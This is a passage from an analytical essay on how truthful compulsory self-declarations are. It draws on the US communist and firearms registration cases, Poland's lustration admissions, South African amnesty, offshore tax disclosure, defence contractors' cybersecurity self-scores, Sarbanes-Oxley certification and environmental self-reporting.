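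Filing with the American register was itself an admission, because the register was only for communists, whereas the German Meldebogen went to every adult. An entry would have been very strong evidence, since hardly anyone outside the Party would have signed up. But no organisation registered, whether or not it had to, so an organisation's absence was no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

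A penalty for false statements doesn't apply to people who make no statement, so the government had to punish failure to register. Each day of failure counted as a separate offence, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. But registering could also lead to prison, so a member had little reason to register unless he thought the government would very probably find him anyway.

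### Albertson and the right to stay silent

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from compelling a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Three of the four dissenting justices in the 1961 case relied on this right, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communist Party of the United States v. Subversive Activities Control Board*. The majority put off the Fifth Amendment question, partly because nobody yet knew whether the officers who would have to sign for the Party would claim the right.

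When the Communist Party still failed to register, the duty passed to its members. The attorney general obtained orders requiring two of them, Albertson and Proctor, to register. Both claimed the right against self-incrimination at every stage, and the Supreme Court set the orders aside in *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965, via Justia).

Registrants had to admit Communist Party membership on the registration form. Membership was not automatically a crime, but prosecutors could use the admission in a case under the 1950 Act or the Smith Act, which punished some members of groups that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. Registrants also had to fill in a second form with their aliases, the offices they had held in the Party and the duties of each office. Prosecutors could use these answers as further evidence, and investigators could use them to find more.

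The government relied on an earlier ruling that a taxpayer could not refuse to file a return merely because some answers might incriminate him, but had to file and object to the particular questions. The justices replied that the questions on a tax return are neutral and meant for the general public, whereas the questions on these forms were aimed at a "highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". Almost any answer on these forms might help prove a crime.

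The Act gave registrants some protection by barring prosecutors from introducing the fact of registration as evidence against them. Prosecutors could still use it as a lead, however, and the protection did not cover the answers on the second form. The justices held that a law can replace the right to silence only if it protects people as fully as silence would.

The government finally argued that the admissions were harmless because the Control Board had already held hearings and found that both men were members. The justices refused to make the right depend on how much officials already knew. They added that it was odd to punish people so heavily for withholding information if it was of no use.

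The ruling against Bryson shows that the right to silence does not include a right to lie. A state can therefore still require declarations from the public and punish lies in them, but ordering a suspect group to confess conflicts with the Fifth Amendment.

### Firearms

The same problem arose outside politics in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act required people to register certain weapons, such as machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns. Anyone who had obtained such a weapon legally was already on record, so the separate duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained one illegally. If Haynes had registered his shotgun, he would have told the government that he had probably broken the law.

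The Supreme Court held that a person who properly claimed the right against self-incrimination had a full defence to a charge of failing to register or of possessing an unregistered weapon. The government could therefore no longer make owners of unlawful weapons fill in the form, which posed no risk to owners of lawful ones. Later that year Congress rewrote the law to stop prosecutors from using registration details as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence, which gave registrants limited immunity.

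## Do more people admit involvement when admission is exempt from punishment?

Under Poland's lustration law of April 1997, people who admitted having worked for or collaborated with the communist security services could still hold public office. This went further than the limited immunity that American gun owners received after *Haynes*. The admissions were public, so nobody could threaten to expose them. Preventing such blackmail of senior officials was the law's main aim, according to a judgment of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Matyjek v. Poland* (2006).

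### From declaration to final ruling

The duty to declare covered people born before 11 May 1972 who held or sought certain public posts, including members of parliament, senior officials, judges, prosecutors, advocates and the heads of public broadcasting. Szczerbiak (2016), in *Why did Poland adopt a radical lustration law in 2006?*, puts their number at about 20,000. They answered yes or no in the first part of a form, and those who answered yes gave details in a second part. The state published the names of those who answered yes in the official gazette, or in election notices if they were standing for parliament or the presidency, but kept the details secret.

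An independent official, the Commissioner for the Public Interest, checked the denials. From 1999 to 2001 he asked the archives about 10,638 people, and he and his deputies interviewed 209 witnesses, all former secret police or military intelligence officers. According to Czarnota's *The Politics of the lustration law in Poland, 1989–2006*, the commissioners complained that these witnesses tried to hide the truth. If the Commissioner doubted a denial, he took the case to three judges at the Warsaw Appellate Court, who had to presume the declaration true until he proved otherwise.

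Either side could appeal to a different panel of the same court, and then ask the Supreme Court to review the case. About 80% of first verdicts were appealed. Anyone the courts finally found to have lied lost his post and could not hold another for ten years. Some of the accused delayed this by sending the court medical certificates, although they were appearing in televised parliamentary debates at the time.

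In October 2006 parliament passed a law that would have replaced declarations with certificates. The Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), which keeps the archive, would have certified what the files contained about each person, and nobody would have faced a penalty for hiding anything. President Lech Kaczyński signed the law on condition that parliament restored the declarations and the penalty for lying. The new system started in March 2007 and covered far more occupations, though the Constitutional Tribunal soon removed journalists, many academics and several other groups. IPN prosecutors now check the declarations, and courts can ban a liar for three to ten years.

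### How many collaborators admitted it?

The figures for the 1997 law come from Czarnota, whose case counts stop in April 2004. Those for the 2006 law come from Kiwała (2022), in *W służbie jawności życia publicznego* ("In the service of openness in public life"), an IPN review of the vetting office's first 15 years.

| | 1997 law | 2006 law, to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 23,598 | about 469,490 |
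| Admissions | 278 | 3,505 |
| Admissions as a share of declarations | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Cases that went to court | 126 | 2,135 |
| Declarations that courts found false | 53 | 1,577 |

The admission counts are approximate. Kiwała describes the 3,505 declarations only as true and bringing no penalty, but they must be admissions, since hundreds of thousands of people truthfully denied involvement. For the earlier law, Czarnota counts 150 admissions from 1999 to 2001, while Gryzlo, citing the political scientist Roman David, gives 315 by the end of 2001.

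Most declarants had nothing to admit, so the 1.2% doesn't measure how often people with links to the secret police admitted them. The fall to 0.7% doesn't show that Poles became less honest, because the later law covered large groups who may have had fewer such links. One of these groups, tax and customs staff, filed more than 32,840 declarations after parliament added them in 2017.

The court cases set an upper limit on the admission rate. If the judges were right about all 53 liars, at least 331 declarants had been involved, and the 278 who admitted it made up at most 84% of them. The Commissioner also dropped 293 cases in which the archives mentioned the person but too few documents had survived to prove collaboration. If all 293 people had collaborated, at most 45% of those involved admitted it.

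A much cruder estimate uses a list that the interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, gave parliament in 1992. It covered politicians and officials on whom his ministry's archives held information, including 39 deputies and 11 senators, about 9% of the two chambers. If 9% of declarants under the 1997 law had collaborated, only 13% of the collaborators admitted it. The 13% figure is probably too low, because Macierewicz himself said that it was not a list of collaborators, and because the secret police had taken a particular interest in opposition activists, many of whom sat in that parliament.

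| Declarants assumed to have been involved | Number involved | Admission rate | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Chance of involvement after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who admitted it and the 53 proven liars | 331 | 84% | 6.2 | 0.2% |
| The same, plus all 293 dropped cases | 624 | 45% | 1.8 | 1.5% |
| 9% of all declarants | about 2,100 | 13% | 1.2 | 7.8% |

The last two columns assume that all innocent declarants denied involvement, and they apply to denials that no one has checked yet. The chances in the first two rows are tiny mainly because few declarants had been involved.

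The upper limit on the admission rate would be 100% if prosecutors proved no declarations false, and it falls as they prove more. It was 69% in May 2022, based on Kiwała's figures for the 2006 law. By January 2026, prosecutors had proven more than 2,184 declarations false (IPN, 2026), which would lower the limit to about 62% if few people had admitted involvement in the meantime.

By May 2022, prosecutors had assessed only 138,880 declarations, about 30% of the total. If the remaining 70% contained provable lies at the same rate, there would be about 5,300 provable lies in all, and the admission rate would be no more than 40%. But prosecutors did not choose declarations at random, so the rate of lies among the unchecked ones may be higher or lower.

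### The cost of an admission

Despite the immunity, admission could still damage a person's career. The justice minister dismissed three prosecutors who had admitted collaboration, although the law provided no such penalty. In April 1999 the national council of advocates called on members who had collaborated to leave the profession. In a 1996 poll, 77% of respondents thought that officials who had been informers should lose their posts. However, the Constitutional Tribunal said in 2003 that people who had admitted links had recently been appointed to prominent posts.

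Politicians who admitted involvement also risked losing votes. Czarnota mentions only one member of parliament among the 150 people who admitted involvement from 1999 to 2001, but the Commissioner had taken 20 parliamentarians to court by April 2004. If half of those 20 had lied, about one in eleven of the known collaborators in parliament had admitted it. That fits Kaminski and Nalepa's model, in which the threshold for admitting involvement is higher the more people stand to lose by it. But the gap between politicians and other declarants may be partly an artefact. The 150 names come from the gazette, so they may leave out candidates who admitted links in an election notice and then lost. The Commissioner had also checked everyone in key state posts by October 2001, when most other declarants were still waiting to be checked.

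Kiwała reports that some people with past links to the security services stay out of public life because they fear exposure, and so avoid choosing whether to admit those links. The admission rate does not include them, although the law has influenced their behaviour too.

### Weaknesses in the check

Some informers could have counted on missing files, as the 293 dropped cases show.

A leak in 2005 gave former informers a better idea of the risk of lying. The journalist Bronisław Wildstein put a list of 240,000 people who had secret police files on the internet. It mixed agents with victims and gave no dates of birth. A few months earlier, Kaminski and Nalepa had warned that opening files to the public can interfere with a lustration law that relies on former informers' uncertainty. An informer who did not find his name on the list had reason to feel safer about denying his past, though the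 list could also have frightened an informer with a rare surname into admitting it.

Poles also had to work out what counted as collaboration. The law covered people who had knowingly and secretly helped the services as informers or assistants. The Constitutional Tribunal held that a person must have gathered information and passed it on, and that a signed promise to collaborate was not enough. The law also excluded people who had only pretended to collaborate. Czarnota thinks courts can hardly ever tell whether someone was pretending, and adds that secret services can find a use for any information, however trivial it looks.

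In 2002 a new parliamentary majority, led by the successors of the Communist Party, twice tried to narrow the definition. The Tribunal struck down most of the first attempt on procedural grounds. The second, in September, excluded people who had passed on information for intelligence, counter-intelligence or border protection. Someone who had informed for military intelligence would therefore have lied by answering "no" in 2001, but could have truthfully answered "no" at the end of 2002.

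Secrecy made it hard to prove that someone suspected of lying had told the truth. Tadeusz Matyjek, a member of parliament, denied collaborating with the secret police, and in December 1999 the court ruled that he had lied. On appeal he argued that the secret police must have registered him without his knowledge, and that he had only private contacts with an officer he knew. The officer who had allegedly recruited him was dead. In February 2000 the appeal judges rejected his case and he lost his seat. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in October because the judges had ignored his request to call two witnesses. He lost again at a second trial, and his last appeal failed in 2003.

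Matyjek and his lawyer could read the secret files only in a special registry at the court. They could take notes, but staff sealed the notebooks and kept them there, so he could not show the notes to an expert or use them at the hearings. The Commissioner had a staff with security clearance and full access to the archives. In *Case of Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the proceedings had been unfair. It did not decide whether he had collaborated, and awarded him only €1,220 for costs.

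An innocent person with a misleading file could reasonably have feared such a trial. Under the 1997 law, the judges decided 73 cases on the merits and sided with the declarant in 20 (27%). Final rulings matched the prosecutors' position in nearly 75% of cases in 2022, according to IPN, and in 86% in 2025.

The case of Lech Wałęsa, the former Solidarity leader and president, involved both forged and missing papers. In 2000 the lustration court accepted his denial after hearing that the secret police had forged documents to discredit him. In 2016 the IPN obtained papers that a communist-era interior minister had kept at home, including a handwritten commitment to collaborate, signed in Wałęsa's name in 1970. Handwriting experts attributed the commitment to Wałęsa, who says the papers are fakes.

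### South Africa's amnesty

*In Exchange for Truth* compares the Polish law with South Africa's amnesty process and describes both as trades. Poland offered public posts in return for the truth, and South Africa offered freedom from prosecution. A South African who had tortured or killed under apartheid could apply to the amnesty committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. If he disclosed everything relevant and the committee accepted that his motive was political, he could no longer be prosecuted or sued for what he had done.

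The commission received about 7,100 applications. By November 2000 the committee had granted 849 and refused 5,392, and it later granted several hundred more. Many of the applicants it refused were prisoners whose crimes it considered non-political. They risked little by applying, since they had already been convicted. Only about 300 applicants had served in the apartheid state's security forces, and most of those were police.

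Two trials in 1996 may explain why so few soldiers applied for amnesty. In August a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, and he named colleagues and superiors. Many security policemen then applied. In October another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and several senior officers of murder charges over a massacre. Police and soldiers had the same offer and the same deadline, but the police had much more reason to expect prosecution. The army had also done much of its killing abroad, where South African prosecutors would have struggled to find witnesses, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the trials.

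Staying silent was easier in South Africa than in Poland. A South African policeman didn't have to say whether he had killed anyone, while a former Polish informer in a listed post had to make a declaration and could conceal his past only by lying. Silence also proved fairly safe in South Africa. The commission passed some 300 cases to prosecutors, who brought only a handful to trial, and in 2025 President Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether officials had blocked the rest.

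### Hidden foreign accounts

American taxpayers have to state on their tax returns, under penalty of perjury, whether they hold a foreign account. In 2009 the IRS said that people who had hidden one would generally escape prosecution if they came forward before it found them and paid the tax they owed, with interest and penalties, plus 20% of the account's highest balance. Otherwise they risked prison and a civil penalty of up to half the balance for each year they had wilfully failed to report the account.

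For example, suppose someone had $1 million in a Swiss account and owed $100,000 in tax, interest and ordinary penalties. He would pay $300,000 under the programme, or $600,000 if the IRS caught him and charged the maximum penalty for one year. Kaminski and Nalepa's formula implies that he should confess only if he thought the chance of detection was at least 50%. If he expected the IRS to charge the maximum for two years, the threshold would fall to 27%. Fear of prison would lower the threshold further, but he would still need to think detection fairly likely.

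In February 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans to evade tax, paid $780 million and began handing over clients' names. This gave many account holders reason to think they might be caught. About 15,000 people joined the 2009 US voluntary disclosure programme.

An earlier offer helps separate the effect of immunity from that of fear. In 2003 the IRS waived its heaviest penalties for people who disclosed offshore accounts, but only about 1,300 came forward. More than ten times as many accepted the harsher terms of 2009. The IRS then raised the charge to 25% of the balance in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012, and people continued to disclose accounts. By 2018, when the IRS closed the last of these programmes, more than 56,000 taxpayers had paid a total of $11.1 billion.

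If immunity had been the main reason people came forward, the 2003 offer should have drawn more admissions. The numbers are consistent with a growing fear of detection, though publicity and better legal advice may also have contributed.

Using tax records, Niels Johannesen and colleagues estimate in *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020) that enforcement led about 50,000 Americans to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most never joined a disclosure programme. They started reporting their accounts without admitting that they had hidden them before, and hoped that the IRS would not ask about earlier years. They made more truthful declarations even though nobody had promised them immunity for the old ones.

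In 2016, journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked records from a law firm that set up offshore companies. The leak raised the fear of detection in Colombia while a disclosure programme was already running there. Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Javier Ávila-Mahecha found in *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (2021) that Colombians exposed by the leak became much more likely to disclose hidden wealth than similar people who were not exposed.

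To isolate the effect of immunity, a government would have to change the penalty for admission without changing the risk of detection. The Netherlands came fairly close when it suspended its fine for people who declared hidden foreign savings from September 2013 until the following July. Disclosures rose sharply. But the government also warned that foreign banks would soon share their clients' details, and some people may have confessed only a little earlier than they otherwise would have. The Dutch offer is therefore some evidence that immunity increases admissions, but it is weaker than the American and Colombian evidence that fear does.

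### Does immunity reward wrongdoers?

Immunity can let a murderer go free or an informer remain a judge, while their victims get no redress. The families of several murdered South African activists, including Steve Biko, challenged the country's amnesty in court, arguing that it violated their constitutional right to have a court settle their claims against the killers. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996. It acknowledged what they were losing, but reasoned that much of the truth about such crimes was known only to the perpetrators, who had no reason to reveal it if they expected punishment.

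Some of the confessions support that reasoning. Phila Ndwandwe, a commander in the African National Congress's armed wing, disappeared in 1988, and the police let her comrades believe she had become an informer. Policemen seeking amnesty later admitted killing her and led investigators to her grave. Without a confession, her family might never have learned what happened to her.

But people are most likely to confess to what they think others can already prove. Many of the policemen who applied for amnesty did so after de Kock had started to talk. Five policemen involved in Biko's interrogation also applied, but claimed he had died after an accidental scuffle. The committee refused them amnesty because it did not believe them. Prosecutors later decided they lacked the evidence to charge anyone, so the threat of prosecution led to neither a full account nor a trial.

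The objection is weaker in Poland, where collaboration was not generally a crime and voters or employers could still reject anyone who admitted it. The IPN could measure how much the immunity achieved by counting the people who admitted involvement but have no surviving file. If there are almost none, the law let confessed collaborators keep their posts in return for information that was already in the archive.

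## How accurate are companies that certify their own compliance?

Unlike a former Polish informer, who knew what he had done, the person who signs a company's compliance attestation may never have seen the systems it describes. The employees who run those systems may never see the attestation. A fine for a false statement also falls on the company's owners, who did not sign it.

### Who knows, who signs and who pays

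A company can falsely certify its compliance without anyone lying, because no one person may know all the relevant facts. For example, an engineer might know that a server lacks a security update, while only a contract manager knows that the server holds military drawings. A vice-president who knows neither fact might then sign a statement that the company protects all such drawings, believing it to be true.

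American courts have disagreed about whether a company "knows" the sum of what its employees know. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England over unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let jurors add the employees' knowledge together. In 2010 another appeals court refused to allow this under the False Claims Act, in a case against the contractor SAIC. SAIC had certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest, although it had ties to firms that could profit from its advice. The court threw out the verdict against SAIC, partly because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors establish the company's knowledge by combining facts that different employees held innocently. A plaintiff can still win by showing that a company recklessly failed to make simple inquiries.

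Even careful staff will often make at least one mistake on a long form. If they judge each of 110 requirements correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only about a third of their forms will contain no mistakes.

The signer's incentives can also differ from the company's. Suppose a false statement would win a contract worth $10 million in profit, but has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would cost the company $60 million. The expected loss from exposure is $12 million, so lying would leave the owners $2 million worse off on average, and they should want the truth. But a manager who would earn a $100,000 bonus from the contract, and lose $200,000 if the lie were exposed, expects to gain $60,000 by signing. He may also have changed jobs before anyone investigates.

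### How defence contractors score themselves

American defence contractors often store controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, which is sensitive but not secret. By the end of 2017 they had to protect it according to NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard with 110 requirements. A contractor must either meet each requirement or have a plan to do so. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covers user authentication, among other subjects.

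Contractors start with 110 points and lose five, three or one for each requirement they fail to meet, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is −203. The method gives almost no credit for partial work, according to slides from DIBCAC (2020), the Defense Department's team of cybersecurity assessors. A score of 70 could mean a company lacks eight of the most important safeguards or forty of the least important. A company without a written security plan cannot calculate a score at all.

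The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of cybersecurity assessment. In a Basic assessment, the contractor scores itself, and the department places low confidence in the result. In a Medium assessment, government assessors examine the contractor's documents, and in a High assessment they also verify that the safeguards work. Since late 2020, contractors bidding for work that involves sensitive unclassified information have generally needed a recent score in a government database, but the scoring method set no pass mark.

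Contractors therefore risked little by admitting poor security, and many admitted it. In a yearly survey that the compliance firm CyberSheath commissions, the average self-reported score was −25 in 2022 and −12 in 2024. It rose to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Study* (2026). Over the last two years, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% to 65%.

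Security may have improved, but the Defense Department was also preparing to require a minimum score from many contractors, which gave those with low scores a new reason to exaggerate. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. Also, only 67% of the 302 contractors in the 2026 survey said they had submitted a score. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes CyberSheath's finding that contractors struggle to produce the evidence their executives need before attesting.

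Another survey, of 273 contractors, seems to contradict the fall in confidence. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* (2026) says 96% were confident their score would survive a review, though only 60% had a current score on file. The first survey counted only people who were at least "very" confident, which may explain much of the difference. Both surveys' sponsors sell compliance products or services, so they benefit if contractors worry about their scores.

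### What government auditors found

For the 2019 audit, the inspector general's staff chose 26 contractors by judgement rather than at random. They dropped 17, for example because a contract had expired or the contractor held no relevant information, and added one they had examined before, leaving ten. The auditors found that contractors did not consistently apply the required safeguards, including strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

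A 2022 audit of universities and research contractors found similar gaps. Two lacked required physical security, and one had no plan for responding to a cyberattack. The DoD Inspector General blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified that contractors complied.

One private assessor also found low compliance. Its clients had implemented only 39% of the requirements on average, and none had implemented them all, according to results published by Cybersecurity Ventures. These contractors knew about the rules and wanted to comply, so others may have done worse. However, companies that need help are also more likely to hire an assessor.

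None of these results shows how much contractors exaggerate. The 2019 audit predates the scoring method, which the department first released that November. A contractor with weak security has exaggerated only if it reports a higher score than it deserves, such as 100 instead of −50. To measure accuracy, government assessors would have to rescore a random sample of contractors and compare the results with the contractors' own scores. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), both kinds of score went into the same database, so the department should have much of the data needed. But its assessors gave priority to important or risky programmes, whose contractors may be unusually careful.

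### Three settlements

Private whistleblowers brought all three of the False Claims Act cases below.

| Company | What it allegedly misrepresented | Settlement | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Its compliance with cybersecurity rules | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | Its score, among other things | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, 2026 | Its compliance when it claimed payment | $13 million | $2.35 million |

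Brian Markus ran cybersecurity compliance at Aerojet, a rocket engine maker, and said the company fired him after he refused to sign a statement that it complied. Aerojet had told its government customers about some of its shortcomings, but Markus argued that it had concealed how serious they were. The government declined to take over his lawsuit, so he pursued it himself, and Aerojet settled on the second day of trial. The Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (2022) describes his claims as allegations.

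MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted these facts when it settled with the Justice Department. According to Mondaq, the corrected score was still higher than the consultant's.

The consultant's report made it much easier to prove that MORSECORP knew its score was wrong. Before July 2022, the company could have said it had misunderstood the standard. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessor found a lower one. The case gives contractors a reason to correct their scores, but it may also discourage them from hiring someone who could find a problem. The Act also covers deliberate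 ignorance and reckless disregard, so avoiding an assessment gives them only limited protection.

ILC makes equipment for the army and NASA. Consultants allegedly told it in 2018 and again in 2024 that it lacked dozens of required safeguards, which would have meant scores of −59 and 21. Its Astrospace business allegedly had no current score on file for about four years, but ILC still billed the government, and the Justice Department treated those bills as false claims. ILC did not admit liability. The whistleblower was its former director of cybersecurity, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

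Markus and the ILC director had jobs that let them see both what the rules required and what their employers had failed to do. Rewards for whistleblowers give such people a reason to disclose what they know, which partly makes up for knowledge being spread among a company's staff. But Hogan Lovells, a law firm, counted only seven settlements in its review of recent cybersecurity cases, while tens of thousands of contractors hold sensitive information.

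### Outside assessment, and its suspension

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because it could not rely on contractors' own scores. Its requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025. At every CMMC level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor | Status in November 2026 |
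|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year | In force |
| 2 (Self) | All 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor, every three years | In force |
| 2 (Certified) | The same 110 | A private assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | The 110 and 24 more | Government assessors | Suspended |

In its 2024 rule, the department expected about 95% of the roughly 80,000 Level 2 companies to need a private assessor. It planned to phase in that requirement from 10 November 2026 but suspended it on 13 July, according to DoD CIO (2026). Officials also had to remove both suspended assessments from existing contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). They may still require self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2.

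Cost was the main reason. The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance would cost a small company about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. Self-assessment saves about $205,000 per certification, but most of the expense remains because the company still has to meet the standard.

During the pause, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, more than half of them in favour of the pause and some reform. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors followed the rules, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, conceded that it still had to resolve this. She also criticised the programme for checking security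 only at a single point in time. Self-assessments have the same weakness, as did union officers' affidavits.

Officials did not rule out cancelling the programme when they announced the pause. A task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Outside assessments were still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that they complained the government often fails to say clearly which information they must protect. A contractor that doesn't know which drawings it must protect cannot confidently say that it protects them all.

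In the CyberSheath survey, 63% of the companies that had already volunteered for an outside assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. Nearly all the volunteers had paid for help preparing, and they presumably expected to pass, so more than a third misjudged how ready they were.

The reliability of an outside assessment depends on the assessor. Contractors choose and pay their own assessors, and the DoD Inspector General found that the department had no quality assurance process to verify that the programme's accreditation body authorised only qualified firms.

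### The secure-software form

In 2024, federal agencies began collecting another compliance attestation from companies that sell them software. The chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, signed a form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The signer stated that the company developed its software in a secure environment, made a good-faith effort to keep its supply chain trustworthy, tracked where its code came from and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. The form included a warning that a false statement could be a crime under section 1001.

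Some of these statements are hard to prove false. A prosecutor could show that a company used no automated tools, but a company with a badly flawed supply chain might still have made a good-faith effort. Agencies also had no routine way to check the answers. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a system in which companies would submit supporting evidence and CISA would validate their attestations, but President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement and left each agency to decide whether to use the form.

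### The chief executive's signature

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make executives personally responsible for what their companies reported. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that bring them important information, and certify that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who wants to avoid bad news must therefore also make a false statement about the controls.

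Section 906 adds a certification with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully.

To impose these penalties, prosecutors must still prove that the signer knew the certification was false. At HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, was the first person to stand trial under the new certification law. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005.

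In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, and researchers have studied whether investors reacted. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no sign that the certifications mattered to the market. But Hsihui Chang and colleagues (2006) found that share prices rose when companies certified, and Beverly Hirtle (2006) found the same for 42 bank holding companies. Investors may have learned more from certification at banks because outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans. Nearly every company certified, and investors could see in advance which ones were in trouble, which would explain a small or absent reaction at other companies.

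Share prices reflect what investors believe, which can be wrong. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined the accounts themselves in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies increasingly inflated their profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. Afterwards they did less of this and more "real" earnings management, which means changing how the business operates to improve its results. For example, a company may cut its advertising in December to meet its profit target. Its accounts are accurate, so the chief executive can honestly certify them, but investors may still think the company is doing better than it is.

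The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls, and the scandals had frightened boards and auditors. The study therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the signature.

### Firms that report their own violations

A company can also admit a violation before anyone accuses it. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, disclosed its cybersecurity failures and received credit for cooperating. It and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. One case isn't enough to tell how much the company saved by coming forward, but an older environmental programme has produced enough disclosures to study.

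Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. The EPA can waive the punitive part of the fine if the firm found the violation through systematic audits, or cut that part by 75% if the firm found it another way. The EPA may still collect whatever the firm saved by breaking the rule.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined which facilities used the programme. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Fear of being checked and the offer of immunity therefore both seem to have mattered, as in the offshore tax programmes, although neither enforcement nor immunity was randomly assigned.

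In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short asked whether disclosing violations predicted real self-policing. They compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that had not, before and after the disclosure. Regulators inspected the disclosers less afterwards, possibly because they trusted them more. The disclosers also improved their compliance and environmental performance. Fewer inspections give regulators fewer chances to find violations, so the environmental improvement is important evidence that the disclosers were policing themselves.

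A new manager may have decided both to disclose violations and to clean up, in which case the disclosure itself didn't cause the improvement. That would matter to a legislator who hoped to reduce pollution by encouraging disclosure, but less to an inspector deciding where to go next, who only needs to know that companies that disclose tend to behave better.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same researchers, followed facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators watched them closely. They were less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. If inspectors watch a firm less closely whenever it discloses, its promise may become less reliable.

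Firms also chose which violations to disclose. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations firms disclosed tended to be minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and often concerned reporting or record-keeping. Disclosing a late form does not show that a factory meets its emissions limits.

### From caught liars to measured accuracy

The contractor settlements and the HealthSouth case began with a suspected lie, so they cannot show how often companies tell the truth. MORSECORP's original score was 246 points above its consultant's, but that gap may be exceptional. The environmental studies compare disclosures with what regulators later recorded. This tests whether a disclosure predicts good conduct, but it doesn't measure how many violations firms failed to disclose.

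Sarah Rice and David Weber came closer to measuring an admission rate in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012). Another section of Sarbanes-Oxley requires companies to report material weaknesses in their financial controls. Rice and Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses. Only a minority had admitted a weakness while their accounts were still wrong, and the share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise money from outside investors were less likely to admit one, as Kaminski and Nalepa's model would predict, since they had more to lose. But some managers may not have discovered the weakness until later, and the sample leaves out companies whose errors never came to light.

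Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit pollution reports from private auditors. They chose and paid the auditors themselves, as American defence contractors do under CMMC. For an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues sent independent teams to measure the same chimneys. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the teams found that 59% did. If every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, 88% of violators received a clean report, so a clean report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of compliance.

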